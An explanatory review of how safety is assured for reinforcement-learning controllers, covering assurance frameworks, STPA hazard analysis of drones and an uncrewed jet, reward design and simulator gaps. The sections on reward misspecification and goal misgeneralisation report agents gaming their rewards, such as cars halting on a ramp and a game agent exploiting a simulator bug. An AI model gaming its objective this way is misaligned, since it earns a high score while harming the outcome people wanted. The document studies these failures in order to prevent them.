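- Argument: the trials placed every object at random, so they represent ordinary missions.
- Assumption: the simulator reproduces the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings.

This layout lets a reviewer accept the 27 collisions and still reject the case, perhaps because objects in a real warehouse are not placed at random.

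The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. It starts with 250 units of energy and loses one at every time step. AMLAS-RL takes the vehicle through six stages.

Stage 1 sets the safety requirements for the vehicle. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on no more than 10% of missions. The limit on time in unsafe zones comes from a hazard study, which found that about 20 steps there could put the goods at substantial risk.

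Stage 2 translates the requirements for the whole system into requirements for the learned part. For a program that detects objects in images, engineers would have to work out how many missed detections the system can tolerate. The vehicle's agent controls everything the vehicle does, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. Engineers still flag the limits on unsafe zones and collisions, because both limits can conflict with reaching the goal.

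In the original AMLAS, stage 3 produces data sets. AMLAS-RL replaces them with a training plan, an internal test plan for the developers, and a verification plan from an independent team. The developers cannot see the verification plan while they build the agent, so it works roughly like a held-out test set for an image classifier, except that the choice of tests is hidden instead of the data.

The developers train the agent in stage 4 and run 1,000 trials of their own. The vehicle reached the goal in 60.2% of them and collided in 7.56%. (A thousand trials can't give 7.56%, so one of those numbers may be a misprint.) It must have run out of energy in the other third or so. Successful missions used only 89 units on average, so when the vehicle ran out, it had probably got stuck or gone in circles rather than narrowly run short.

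In stage 5 the verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials and used the model to calculate the same measures.

| Measure | Required | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Mathematical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
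| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The agent passed the general tests but failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3, so their example never qualifies for deployment. This result is the best evidence for the method, because the developers' tests had found nothing wrong.

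A reviewer could still argue that the result is too harsh or too lenient. The 60% requirement covers missions in general and may not need to hold for a set of unusually hard starts. If it doesn't, the agent has missed only the limit on unsafe zones. That limit applies to every mission, but the table gives averages. If the agent spent 40 steps in unsafe zones in a third of missions and three steps in the rest, the average would be about 15, which looks like a pass even though a third of the missions broke the limit.

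Some of the printed formulas also contradict the text. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. One formula for the mathematical model requires a collision on at least 60% of missions, because it uses the code for "collided" instead of "reached the goal". The reported results suggest that these errors are only in the paper, but a certifier would need to know whether the program has them too. AMLAS-RL helps because it requires developers to log the reward function.

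Stage 6 tests the agent inside the complete system. Engineers watch whole missions and log the sequence of actions that led to each error, since a single action may reveal little. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has learned always to drive in reverse. It could meet all three requirements and still endanger its goods, depending on how it carries them.

### SAFE-RL and its questions

A known weakness of assurance cases is that people who set out to support a claim tend to look for evidence in its favour. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They instead propose SAFE-RL, a framework of 17 questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, management of risk, and human control. Developers have to support each answer by choosing from prepared options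 or writing their own justification.

One author drafted the framework, and two others with drone experience reviewed it, which prompted five more questions. An outside expert in reinforcement learning then suggested further changes. The two reviewers and the expert each applied the framework to their own project. The abstract describes all three projects as small-drone applications, but the text lists two with drones and one with small ground vehicles.

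The first reviewer's project concerned drones that avoid obstacles and keep their distance from each other. One question is whether the system can detect situations outside its training. The reviewer answered that the system would calculate how far each observation lies from the training data, allowing for that data's normal variation, and raise an alert when readings passed set thresholds. This answer was specific enough that an outsider could ask for the thresholds and test them.

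The second project was about battery use and route planning. Its reviewer answered the same question with "I don't have a complete answer for this" and then assumed that the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. Dearstyne and colleagues still show a tick beside this answer.

For the ground vehicles, the outside expert said that an algorithm based on the system's dynamics would detect an adversary. Asked whether the system highlights critical states for a human overseer, the expert answered "not applicable", because only the people who train the vehicles oversee them. The question still received a cross, which seems right, since a missing overseer is a safety problem when human control is one of the framework's goals.

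Three projects are too few to show how well the questions work in general, but the tick for an incomplete answer suggests that the questions don't remove the bias Dearstyne and colleagues see in assurance cases. Somebody has to be willing to mark an answer as inadequate, and in these examples the people answering had also helped shape the framework. AMLAS-RL's hidden verification plan seems a stronger safeguard, because people who didn't build the agent are responsible for finding its failures.

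### What an outsider could do with each

| | RLQP | AMLAS-RL | SAFE-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main product | Test results, a comparison of agents and an approval decision | A safety argument with evidence from six stages | Supported answers to 17 questions |
| Grounds for rejecting an agent | None stated in numbers | A missed requirement, or a gap in the argument | An answer the reviewer finds inadequate |
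| Reported use | Its own team's drone simulations | Its own team's vehicle simulation | Two of its authors and the outside expert who advised them |

AMLAS-RL gives an outsider the clearest grounds for rejecting an agent, because the team sets numerical requirements before training. The outsider still has to judge whether those numbers are adequate. A vehicle that fails to arrive on 40% of its missions would satisfy the first requirement, and AMLAS-RL assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct; they have to be justified in the wider safety case.

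None of the three teams reports that outsiders have used its framework. The original AMLAS has a slightly longer record. Imrie and colleagues cite a safety case by Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) for a learned component on the QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle. That safety case applied three AMLAS stages to an existing agent, so it didn't test whether the method helps during development.

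A team could also combine the frameworks. RLQP's perturbation tests would make good evidence for stage 5 of AMLAS-RL, and a reviewer could use SAFE-RL's questions to check an assurance case for missing topics.

### Where RLQP has no pass marks

The slides and the abstract promise a decision about each agent but leave several numbers open:

- how often the agent may break each requirement
- how strong the perturbations must be
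- how many episodes the team must run
- how high a failure rate rules out every candidate

Senczyszyn and colleagues mention "standardized perturbation testing" and "statistical robustness bounds", which suggests they have a method for the perturbations and for the uncertainty in the results. But they give no values for either in the abstract.

The delivery drone study shows why the values matter. It concluded that the agent was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, provided that obstacles resembled those in training. At that wind speed the agent succeeded in 95% of its attempts, and even in still air it had come closer to a tree than the required 0.25 m. Another team could reject the agent on the same results, and no stated rule would show which team was right.

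The strength of the perturbations is equally undefined. In the September 2025 slides, the agent's success rate falls to 55% in "heavy wind". In the later study, the rate is 55% in "medium wind" of 9 m/s and 40% in heavy wind of 18 m/s. A requirement to withstand heavy wind would therefore mean little without a specified speed.

One defence is that a general framework shouldn't set these numbers, because more crashes are acceptable for a drone over an empty test range than for one over a town. The levels in DO-178C also come from an assessment of the particular aircraft. For an Army system, the numbers could come from materiel release, whose documents include a formal acceptance of the remaining risk of accidents.

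That is a good reason to let the customer choose the pass marks, but RLQP sets no deadline for choosing them. A team can wait until step 6, when it already knows how its agents performed, and pick a pass mark that one of them meets. RLQP could still leave the choice to the customer but require it in step 1, before anyone trains an agent.

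## Hazard analysis of a learned policy

A customer can set pass marks only for hazards that someone has identified. RLQP uses RL-STPA to look for hazards. RL-STPA is a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT.

### How STPA works

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly start from a part that breaks and follow the consequences. STPA also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the design, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software shut the engines down 40 m above the surface.

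STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to some process and receives feedback about it. Analysts look for ways in which this loop could allow harm. For the delivery drone, they would take these steps:

1. List the losses to prevent. Senczyszyn and colleagues name death or injury, property damage, a damaged drone and a failed mission.
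2. List the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The drone has three: it comes too close to an obstacle, it fails to reach its target, or it fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as staying at least 0.25 m from obstacles.
3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
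4. Go through each command and work out when it would be unsafe.
5. Write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why the system might fail to carry out a safe one.
6. Turn the results into requirements.

In step 4, a command can be unsafe in four ways. If a hand-written autopilot had a command to brake, the analysts might write:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
| --- | --- |
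| Not given | The autopilot doesn't brake as the drone approaches a trunk |
| Given, but hazardous | It brakes hard in open air with another drone close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It brakes only when the trunk is half a metre away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brake before the drone has slowed enough |

Step 5 depends on the controller's process model and control algorithm. The process model is the information the controller holds about the current situation, and the control algorithm is the rule that turns this information into commands. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's speed signals can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working. The controller for the automatic wheel brakes then registers the aircraft as stationary and doesn't brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. Once analysts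 find this scenario, engineers can require the controller to confirm a zero reading with a second source.

STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. A drone flying 10 cm from a branch in still air probably won't hit it, but a gust could push the drone into the branch, so the analysts record a hazard whether or not the drone crashes. They also record an unsafe command even when a safeguard exists to catch it, because the safeguard may not work.

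The Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored a joint effort by civil aviation authorities to evaluate STPA for aviation safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) evaluates STPA for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems.

### Where a single network gets in the way

The list of losses and hazards doesn't depend on how the drone's controller works, so a learned policy leaves it unchanged. The first difficulty is the control structure, which would show a conventional autopilot as several controllers with named commands passing between them, but shows a policy network as a single box.

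Analysts can ask when a command to brake would be unsafe, but they can't name the purpose of a single set of control settings. Whether those settings are safe depends on the exact situation and the settings that follow. Dividing each of 20 sensor readings into just ten ranges would give 10^20 situations. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that a naive analysis of every combination of state and action quickly becomes intractable.

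Loss scenarios are harder still, because nobody can read the process model or the control algorithm from the weights. If the drone turns too late, the policy may have overestimated the distance to the tree, or it may have estimated the distance correctly and turned late anyway because training rewarded speed. The first fault might call for a better sensor and the second for a larger penalty, but the flight path could look the same in both cases.

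### What RL-STPA changes

RL-STPA replaces much of the reasoning about the controller with experiments on a trained agent. The team first splits the mission into subtasks. Senczyszyn and colleagues identified three from successful flights: take-off and flight to a point, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The agent still trains on the whole mission but is tested on each subtask separately.

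The team then flies each subtask under perturbations. The method includes the following ranges:

- Sensors: random noise, up to half the field of view blocked, and delays of up to five frames
- Controls: random noise and a lag of up to five time steps
- Surroundings: wind of up to 40 mph (about 18 m/s), fog and moving obstacles

The team identifies unsafe actions in the resulting flight paths and looks for conditions in which they tend to occur. It uses the findings to set limits on where the agent may fly and to change the reward function or the training programme. It then retrains the agent and repeats the tests until the results satisfy the mission's objectives.

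Splitting the mission makes the analysis practical but loses some of the benefit of STPA, which Leveson and Thomas offer as an alternative to methods that break a system into parts, such as dividing a flight into climb and cruise. Such a division works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole. The obstacle test always starts the drone at a fixed distance from the obstacle, but on a delivery the drone would arrive from open air, possibly at 15 m/s and halfway through a turn. A team could reduce this mismatch by recording the drone's speed and heading at the edge of the forest on complete missions and starting the obstacle tests with those values.

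Senczyszyn and colleagues keep STPA's four types of unsafe command but apply them to "obstacle avoidance" as a whole:

| Type | Unsafe action by the agent | Resulting hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | It doesn't avoid an obstacle that it is approaching | Too close to an obstacle |
| Provided | It takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle | Fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre |
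| Too early, too late or out of order | It reacts too late to avoid the obstacle safely | Too close to an obstacle |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It reacts, but not strongly enough | Too close to an obstacle |

The agent has no "avoid obstacle" command, so the analysts have to judge what it did from the flight path. If the drone turns late and weakly and then clips a trunk, the last two entries both fit.

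The last entry also looks misplaced. Leveson and Thomas treat a command of the wrong strength as a case of the second type, and use the fourth type for commands that last the wrong length of time. As a result, the table doesn't cover a drone that turns in time and hard enough but straightens out before it has passed the tree. It also doesn't cover a turn that is too hard when there really is an obstacle, a failure the tests later found.

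### The drone experiment

The published results cover the agent's obstacle avoidance after its 20 million training steps. In each episode, the drone had to get past an obstacle to reach a target on the far side. The team flew only 20 episodes per condition, so each success rate is a rough estimate.

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate | Failures in 20 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tree | None | 100% | 0 |
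| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% | 0 |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% | 1 |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% | 9 |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% | 12 |
| Cluster of three trees | None | 90% | 2 |

The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is large enough to guide further testing, even with so few episodes. Tests at 6 and 7.5 m/s would show whether the agent degrades gradually or fails beyond some point. The result at 18 m/s is harder to interpret because that wind is faster than the drone's 15 m/s speed limit. A drone that kept to the limit relative to the air would drift backwards in a headwind, so the 40% figure may depend a good deal on how the simulator represents wind.

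Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures near the three-tree cluster to evasive action that was too weak. At 9 m/s, they found that the agent reacted sometimes too weakly and sometimes too strongly. These findings describe how the drone failed but only partly explain why. The team can show that wind and failures occur together, but accepts that the causes inside the network remain largely unknown.

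They also defined a penalty for near misses:

Penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

Here d is the rangefinder's measured distance to the obstacle, in metres. The penalty is zero at 0.25 m, −1 at 0.20 m and −5 on contact. A score like this separates a drone that comes just inside 0.25 m from one that nearly hits the tree, whereas a success rate counts both as successes.

Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level to give the agent more experience of wind. In their September 2025 slides, they report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. In their 2026 paper, they leave the results after retraining for future work.

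The improvement is plausible, since practice in wind should help. But if the agent trained at the same wind speeds as the test, the 95% doesn't show how it would perform at other speeds. A better check would use speeds it hadn't trained at. It would also repeat the calm-air test, because further training can worsen behaviour that was good before. The slides give a success rate but no distances, so the retrained agent could be reaching its target more often while still flying too close to trees.

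### The claim that the agent was safe

Some evidence supports the 2026 paper's conclusion that the original agent was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, among obstacles that don't vary in size. The drone got past a single tree in 59 of 60 episodes at or below that wind speed. Restricting an agent to conditions where it performs well is also a sensible use of hazard analysis.

However, the agent had already broken the 0.25 m limit in the baseline test, the easiest condition tested, with one tree and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that this didn't lead to a loss, but coming too close to an obstacle is the first hazard on their own list, and under STPA a near miss still violates a safety constraint. The method therefore doesn't seem to permit calling the agent safe.

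The team's second safety constraint offers a possible defence, because it allows a breach of the 0.25 m distance if something detects the breach and prevents a collision. But 20 flights without a collision in still air don't show that the agent detects breaches. To test this, the team would have to place the drone 0.15 m from a trunk, add a gust and see whether it moves away.

The 2025 slides instead describe the baseline's minimum separation as "maintained". The team may have trained another agent between the talk and the paper, or measured the distance differently. A reviewer could resolve this by asking for the closest approach in each of the 20 episodes, which would also show whether the drone missed the limit by 1 cm or 20 cm.

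Even without the breach, the approved conditions don't suit the mission. The drone has to deliver packages through a forest, where trees vary in size and grow in clusters, and it failed 2 of 20 attempts at a cluster in still air. It also has to pass more than one tree per delivery. If it has a 95% chance of getting past each tree, independently of the others, it completes about 60% of deliveries that involve ten trees. The experiment supports only the conclusion that this agent usually gets past a single familiar tree in light wind.

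### An analysis of the aircraft around the agent

The US Air Force used STPA differently on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* reports that agents flew it for three hours over the Eglin range in Florida in July 2023, after millions of hours in simulation and flights on the X-62. Bowers and Thomas confirm in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* that the agents had learned by deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks.

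Bowers, a flight test engineer, and Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, assumed that the agent could do anything at any time and asked whether the safeguards around it could cope. They didn't try to look inside the network. Their control structure included the remote pilot, the operator who loaded the agent's tasks, the pilot of a crewed chase aircraft and the test conductor. It also included the flight computer, which clipped the agent's commands to set limits and disconnected the agent if the aircraft left its permitted range of speed or altitude. The work took 11 days over three sessions, including training.

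The analysis found four main problems:

- The flight computer checked each command separately, so it would allow unsafe combinations. A hard pull and a fast roll might each be within limits but overstress the aircraft together. It also kept no history of commands, so it couldn't stop the agent from rolling left and right in growing swings.
- Testers couldn't easily change the speed and altitude at which the computer disconnected the agent. To test the mechanism, they would have had to fly to the real limits.
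- The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent wasn't in control. Pilot and agent could therefore each be waiting for the other to act.
- A scripted manoeuvre, meant to level the aircraft before the remote pilot took over, introduced risks of its own.

According to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the team created new safeguards against unsafe combinations and concluded that the aircraft needed a new mechanism to keep it within its approved range. For the confusion over control, the abstract mentions only proposed safeguards. Bowers and Thomas add that the aircraft's design was already settled, so some problems got "band-aids" such as extra test procedures. They recommend using STPA during design.

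This is fairly good evidence that STPA is useful, because the team applied it after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments and still found problems. The evidence would be stronger if none of the people reporting the benefits had helped develop the method.

All four findings concern equipment and people. They would still apply if the laboratory replaced the agent with a better one, because the analysis does not rely on assumptions about how the agent behaves. For the same reason, they cannot be used to estimate how often the agent would need to be stopped. RL-STPA covers the agent's behaviour, but its drone example leaves out the people and equipment around the agent. A delivery company would need to analyse both, including who can order the drone to land and what that person can see.

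### Why the list of hazards may be incomplete

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe command "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe command fits at least one of them. Analysts can still miss a command, or a situation in which a command is unsafe. The drone study also has a gap in its safety constraints. It lists three hazards, but both constraints concern the distance from obstacles, so neither requires the drone to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

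Experienced flight testers also leave gaps in their hazard analyses. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320. They examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways these could be unsafe. Their first list of hazards had five entries, and they added two more in later rounds, including the danger to people from moving propellers and high electrical power. They also removed an unsafe action that could occur only after several other mistakes. Removing it kept the analysis manageable, but a sequence of mistakes can still cause an accident. They found that STPA had difficulty identifying specific hardware or software failures.

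The step that explains why unsafe commands occur is especially open-ended. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. For a learned policy, much of this step consists of tests, so there are gaps in the tests as well. The drone's published tests varied the wind and the arrangement of trees, but not sensor noise, fog or delays. None combined a tree cluster with wind, although the two would often occur together in a forest.

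Two teams can estimate how many unsafe actions they have missed by working separately and comparing their lists. If one team finds 40 unsafe actions, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same obscure cases.

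Missing hazards also distort any later estimate of risk. MIL-STD-882 ranks hazards partly by probability, which STPA doesn't supply. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021) suggests using the effectiveness of the safeguards instead, such as by giving more credit for designing a hazard out than for training people to avoid it. RL-STPA does produce failure rates, but each applies to one test condition. If 90% of flights took place in wind of up to 2.25 m/s, 8% at 4.5 m/s and 2% at 9 m/s, the drone would fail at a single tree about 1.3% of the time, with more than two-thirds of the failures in the windiest 2% of flights. If nobody had thought to test wind, the same calculation would have given a failure rate of zero.

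## Evidence from the reward function, the simulator and the training run

A hazard on the team's list affects what the agent learns only if the simulator can produce it and the reward function penalizes it. A reviewer therefore needs to examine the simulator, the reward function and the records of the training run.

### The risk a reward function accepts

A reward function is a requirement in executable form, and its numbers settle how much crash risk a faster delivery is worth.

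Suppose a delivery drone earns 5 extra points for taking a shortcut between two trees, but has a 2% chance of crashing there and losing 100 points. The expected loss is 2 points, so the shortcut gains 3 points on average and training will favour it. Over 50 deliveries, the drone would earn 250 extra points and crash about once, so the engineer would have to raise the crash penalty above 250 points to stop training from favouring the shortcut.

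A reviewer can calculate the accepted risk before anyone trains an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare three outcomes: a successful trip, a crash on the way, and not setting out at all. They then look for the crash probability p at which setting out scores the same as staying put:

G(stay) = (1 − p) × G(success) + p × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for an outcome. If a delivery earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000 and staying on the pad earns nothing, p is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Even though the crash penalty is ten times the value of a delivery, flying earns more on average than staying put as long as fewer than one flight in 11 crashes. To lower that threshold to one in 10,000, the engineer would need a penalty of about a million points.

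Knox and colleagues applied this check to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a drive than to leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. Under the strictest, a policy could have crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver and still been approved. These were research projects, and one used a racing game, so they don't show what a developer would submit to an authority. But the errors were large, and simple arithmetic was enough to find them.

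A developer might reply that a huge penalty stops the agent from learning, because an agent that crashes on most flights early in training would score best by never leaving the pad. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the full value as the agent improves. The training records should then show which penalty applied at each stage and that training finished with the full one.

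They also warn against rewarding how a car drives instead of the outcome, as 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed did. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only in the conditions where it was tuned. The delivery drone's team also changed its reward after a test, but that change seems justified because the reward had omitted the 0.25 m limit, which was already a requirement.

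### A high score for the wrong behaviour

Reward misspecification means that the reward function measures something other than what people want, so an agent can earn a high score by behaving badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which cars joined a highway from a ramp. An agent controlled some of the cars, and a model of human driving controlled the rest. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed, which seems almost equivalent.

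Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because most of the traffic was already on the highway and no longer had to slow down for merging cars. But the average journey took longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck. The agents' behavior changed suddenly as the researchers increased the network size.

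Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed reward functions in four simulators, and five led to worse results on the true objective. Reward functions that gave the right goals the wrong weights caused harm in one case out of four, while those that measured the wrong thing, such as speed instead of journey time, did so in three out of four. The ninth, which measured speed only near the merge, also caused harm. Nine cases are too few to rank the types of mistake with any confidence.

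The speed reward did little harm with a small network, which is worrying for a reviewer. If a developer moves to a larger network, earlier evidence that the reward function works may no longer apply, even if the function is unchanged. The reward is also unsuitable as a pass mark, because in these cases it rose while the behaviour got worse. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues tell developers to assume that the reward shows little beyond whether the agent is learning.

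Recent theoretical work describes a similar problem in generative models that learn from human preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward r into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an output really is, and s is a feature that raters happened to favor but that doesn't make an output acceptable. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. If α is less than 1, training can raise the reward r by raising s alone. In one example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked like a good predictor of it. The analysis doesn't cover control agents, but the traffic agents failed in much the same way.

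### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent behaves well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in other environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

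Reaching the coin and going right earned the same 10 points in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. The delivery drone could make a similar mistake if every simulated forest had its target in the largest clearing. It would pass any test that used the same kind of forest, but then take a package to the wrong clearing at a real site.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Later experiments suggest that 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the easier one required different behaviour. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about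 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

Training levels where the two goals differ may have little effect if they are rare. Suppose the total reward for an episode always lies between 0 and 1, and the goals differ in only 1% of training levels. An agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may end before it removes such a small shortfall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with a method that searches for levels in which the agent has high regret, meaning it earns much less than the best possible policy would. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret wherever that goal and the intended one differ, so the search picks those levels more often. The strongest version worked in all three games whenever training included any such levels. However, it calculated the best possible score exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not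 in a forest. When the researchers estimated that score instead, the search did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

The method therefore doesn't seem ready for developers to rely on. A reviewer can still ask which features always occurred together in training, and whether the team tested the agent when those features occurred separately.

### Limits on an average

Constrained reinforcement learning puts a limit on a separate cost function, like the one in step 3 of RLQP, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a penalty. If the cost is one point for every time step that the drone spends within 0.25 m of an obstacle, the algorithm tries to solve:

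maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

Many algorithms combine reward and cost into one score, E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total cost and d is the limit on the average cost. During training, the multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above d, which increases the penalty for violations, and falls when the average is below d. With neural networks, this procedure doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets even the average limit.

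A policy that meets a limit on average cost can still have very bad episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. If 90 out of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10, well within the limit, even though one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

A limit on average cost restricts how common high-cost episodes can be, but it sets no maximum for any single episode. Because costs are never negative, an average of 25 means that at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most one in 40 can have a cost of 1,000 or more.

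How much this matters depends on what the cost measures. If a flight costs 1 when the drone crashes and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the crash rate. A limit of 0.001 then means at most one crash per thousand flights, which may be what the customer wants. If the cost counts time steps spent too close to trees, clean flights can keep the average low even when some flights are dangerous. The AMLAS-RL vehicle's average time in unsafe zones has the same problem.

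Tetteh and Fleming also measured how often constrained methods exceed their limits. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, in which a small robot must reach goals among hazards. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was again 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and calculated the average cost of all 100 and of the worst ten.

Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task exceeded the cost limit on average. In all nine, the worst ten episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. The one combination that met the limit on average had an average cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. It also barely performed the task, earning a reward of 2.9 against about 25 for the best algorithms.

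When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on these tasks, the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came near the limit. They had better results with simulated robots that run or walk under a speed limit. On three of the four robots, their own method kept the average of the worst ten episodes within the limit in every training run.

The results suggest that the worst episodes are controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. A running robot can slow down a little and still earn most of its reward, but a robot that has to cross a field of hazards may be unable to avoid them without losing much of its reward. A drone in a forest seems closer to the second case. Most of the results come from only three training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't accept training with a constraint as evidence that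 the agent respects it.

### What has to be true of the simulator

A flaw in the simulator can lead an agent to behave badly even when the reward is well designed. In a video game about flying over a river, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without flying.

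*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's results in the two. According to the paper, an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. The drone's simulator could show every leaf in the wrong colour without affecting a policy that relies on a rangefinder. But a small performance gap for one policy doesn't prove that the simulator is good enough for another, which may fly in conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

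The match that Ribeiro and colleagues want between simulation and reality covers the vehicle's performance limits and response times, disturbances in the environment, communication delays and interactions with other agents, with stricter demands for more critical uses. Van Wesel and Goodloe add that developers should state their assumptions about sensor noise and component failures, because a learned system's behaviour depends on the data it learned from. For the delivery drone, the checks might look like this:

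| Part of the simulation | Possible error | Check against measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | The motors lose no power as the battery drains | Replay the commands from real flights and compare the flight paths |
| Sensors | The rangefinder detects every thin branch | Compare simulated and real readings from the same positions |
| Delays | Commands take effect at once | Time the interval between a sensor reading and the motors' response |
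| Other actors | Birds and other drones ignore the drone | Compare their simulated movements with recorded encounters |

The team also has to decide how closely the simulator must match real flight, and the drone's requirements can help. If the simulated and real flight paths drift 0.3 m apart within a second, a simulated flight that passes 0.25 m from a tree doesn't show whether the real drone would hit it.

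Engineers should also tune the simulator on some of the recorded flights and check it against others. Otherwise they can't tell whether it predicts new flights or only reproduces the ones used to tune it. The most useful recordings would come from gusty flights close to trees, but a team probably has the fewest of these.

Imrie and colleagues will need such checks when they repeat their simulated study with a physical robot, as they plan to do.

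### Domain randomisation and measured gaps

Developers can't measure everything exactly, so they often vary the values they are unsure about, a technique called domain randomisation. Each training episode might use a different wind speed, package weight and level of sensor noise, so that the policy has to cope with the whole range. Adding wind to the drone's training was a simple case. The technique is most likely to help when real conditions fall within the chosen ranges. It can't make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out, so varying the package weight won't teach the drone about the extra lift near the ground.

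Randomisation also makes simulated success rates harder to interpret. If the simulator samples wind speeds uniformly between 0 and 18 m/s, half of its episodes have winds above 9 m/s, which might occur on only a few days a year at the real site. The success rate depends on the ranges the engineer chose, so it doesn't predict how often real deliveries will succeed.

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) compared several training methods on a robot and found mismatches between simulated and real performance in both directions. Some methods did well in simulation but didn't transfer reliably to the hardware. Policies that did transfer often had lower success rates in the heavily randomised simulation than in reality. A simulated success rate can therefore overstate or understate real performance, and it's impossible to tell which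 from the rate alone.

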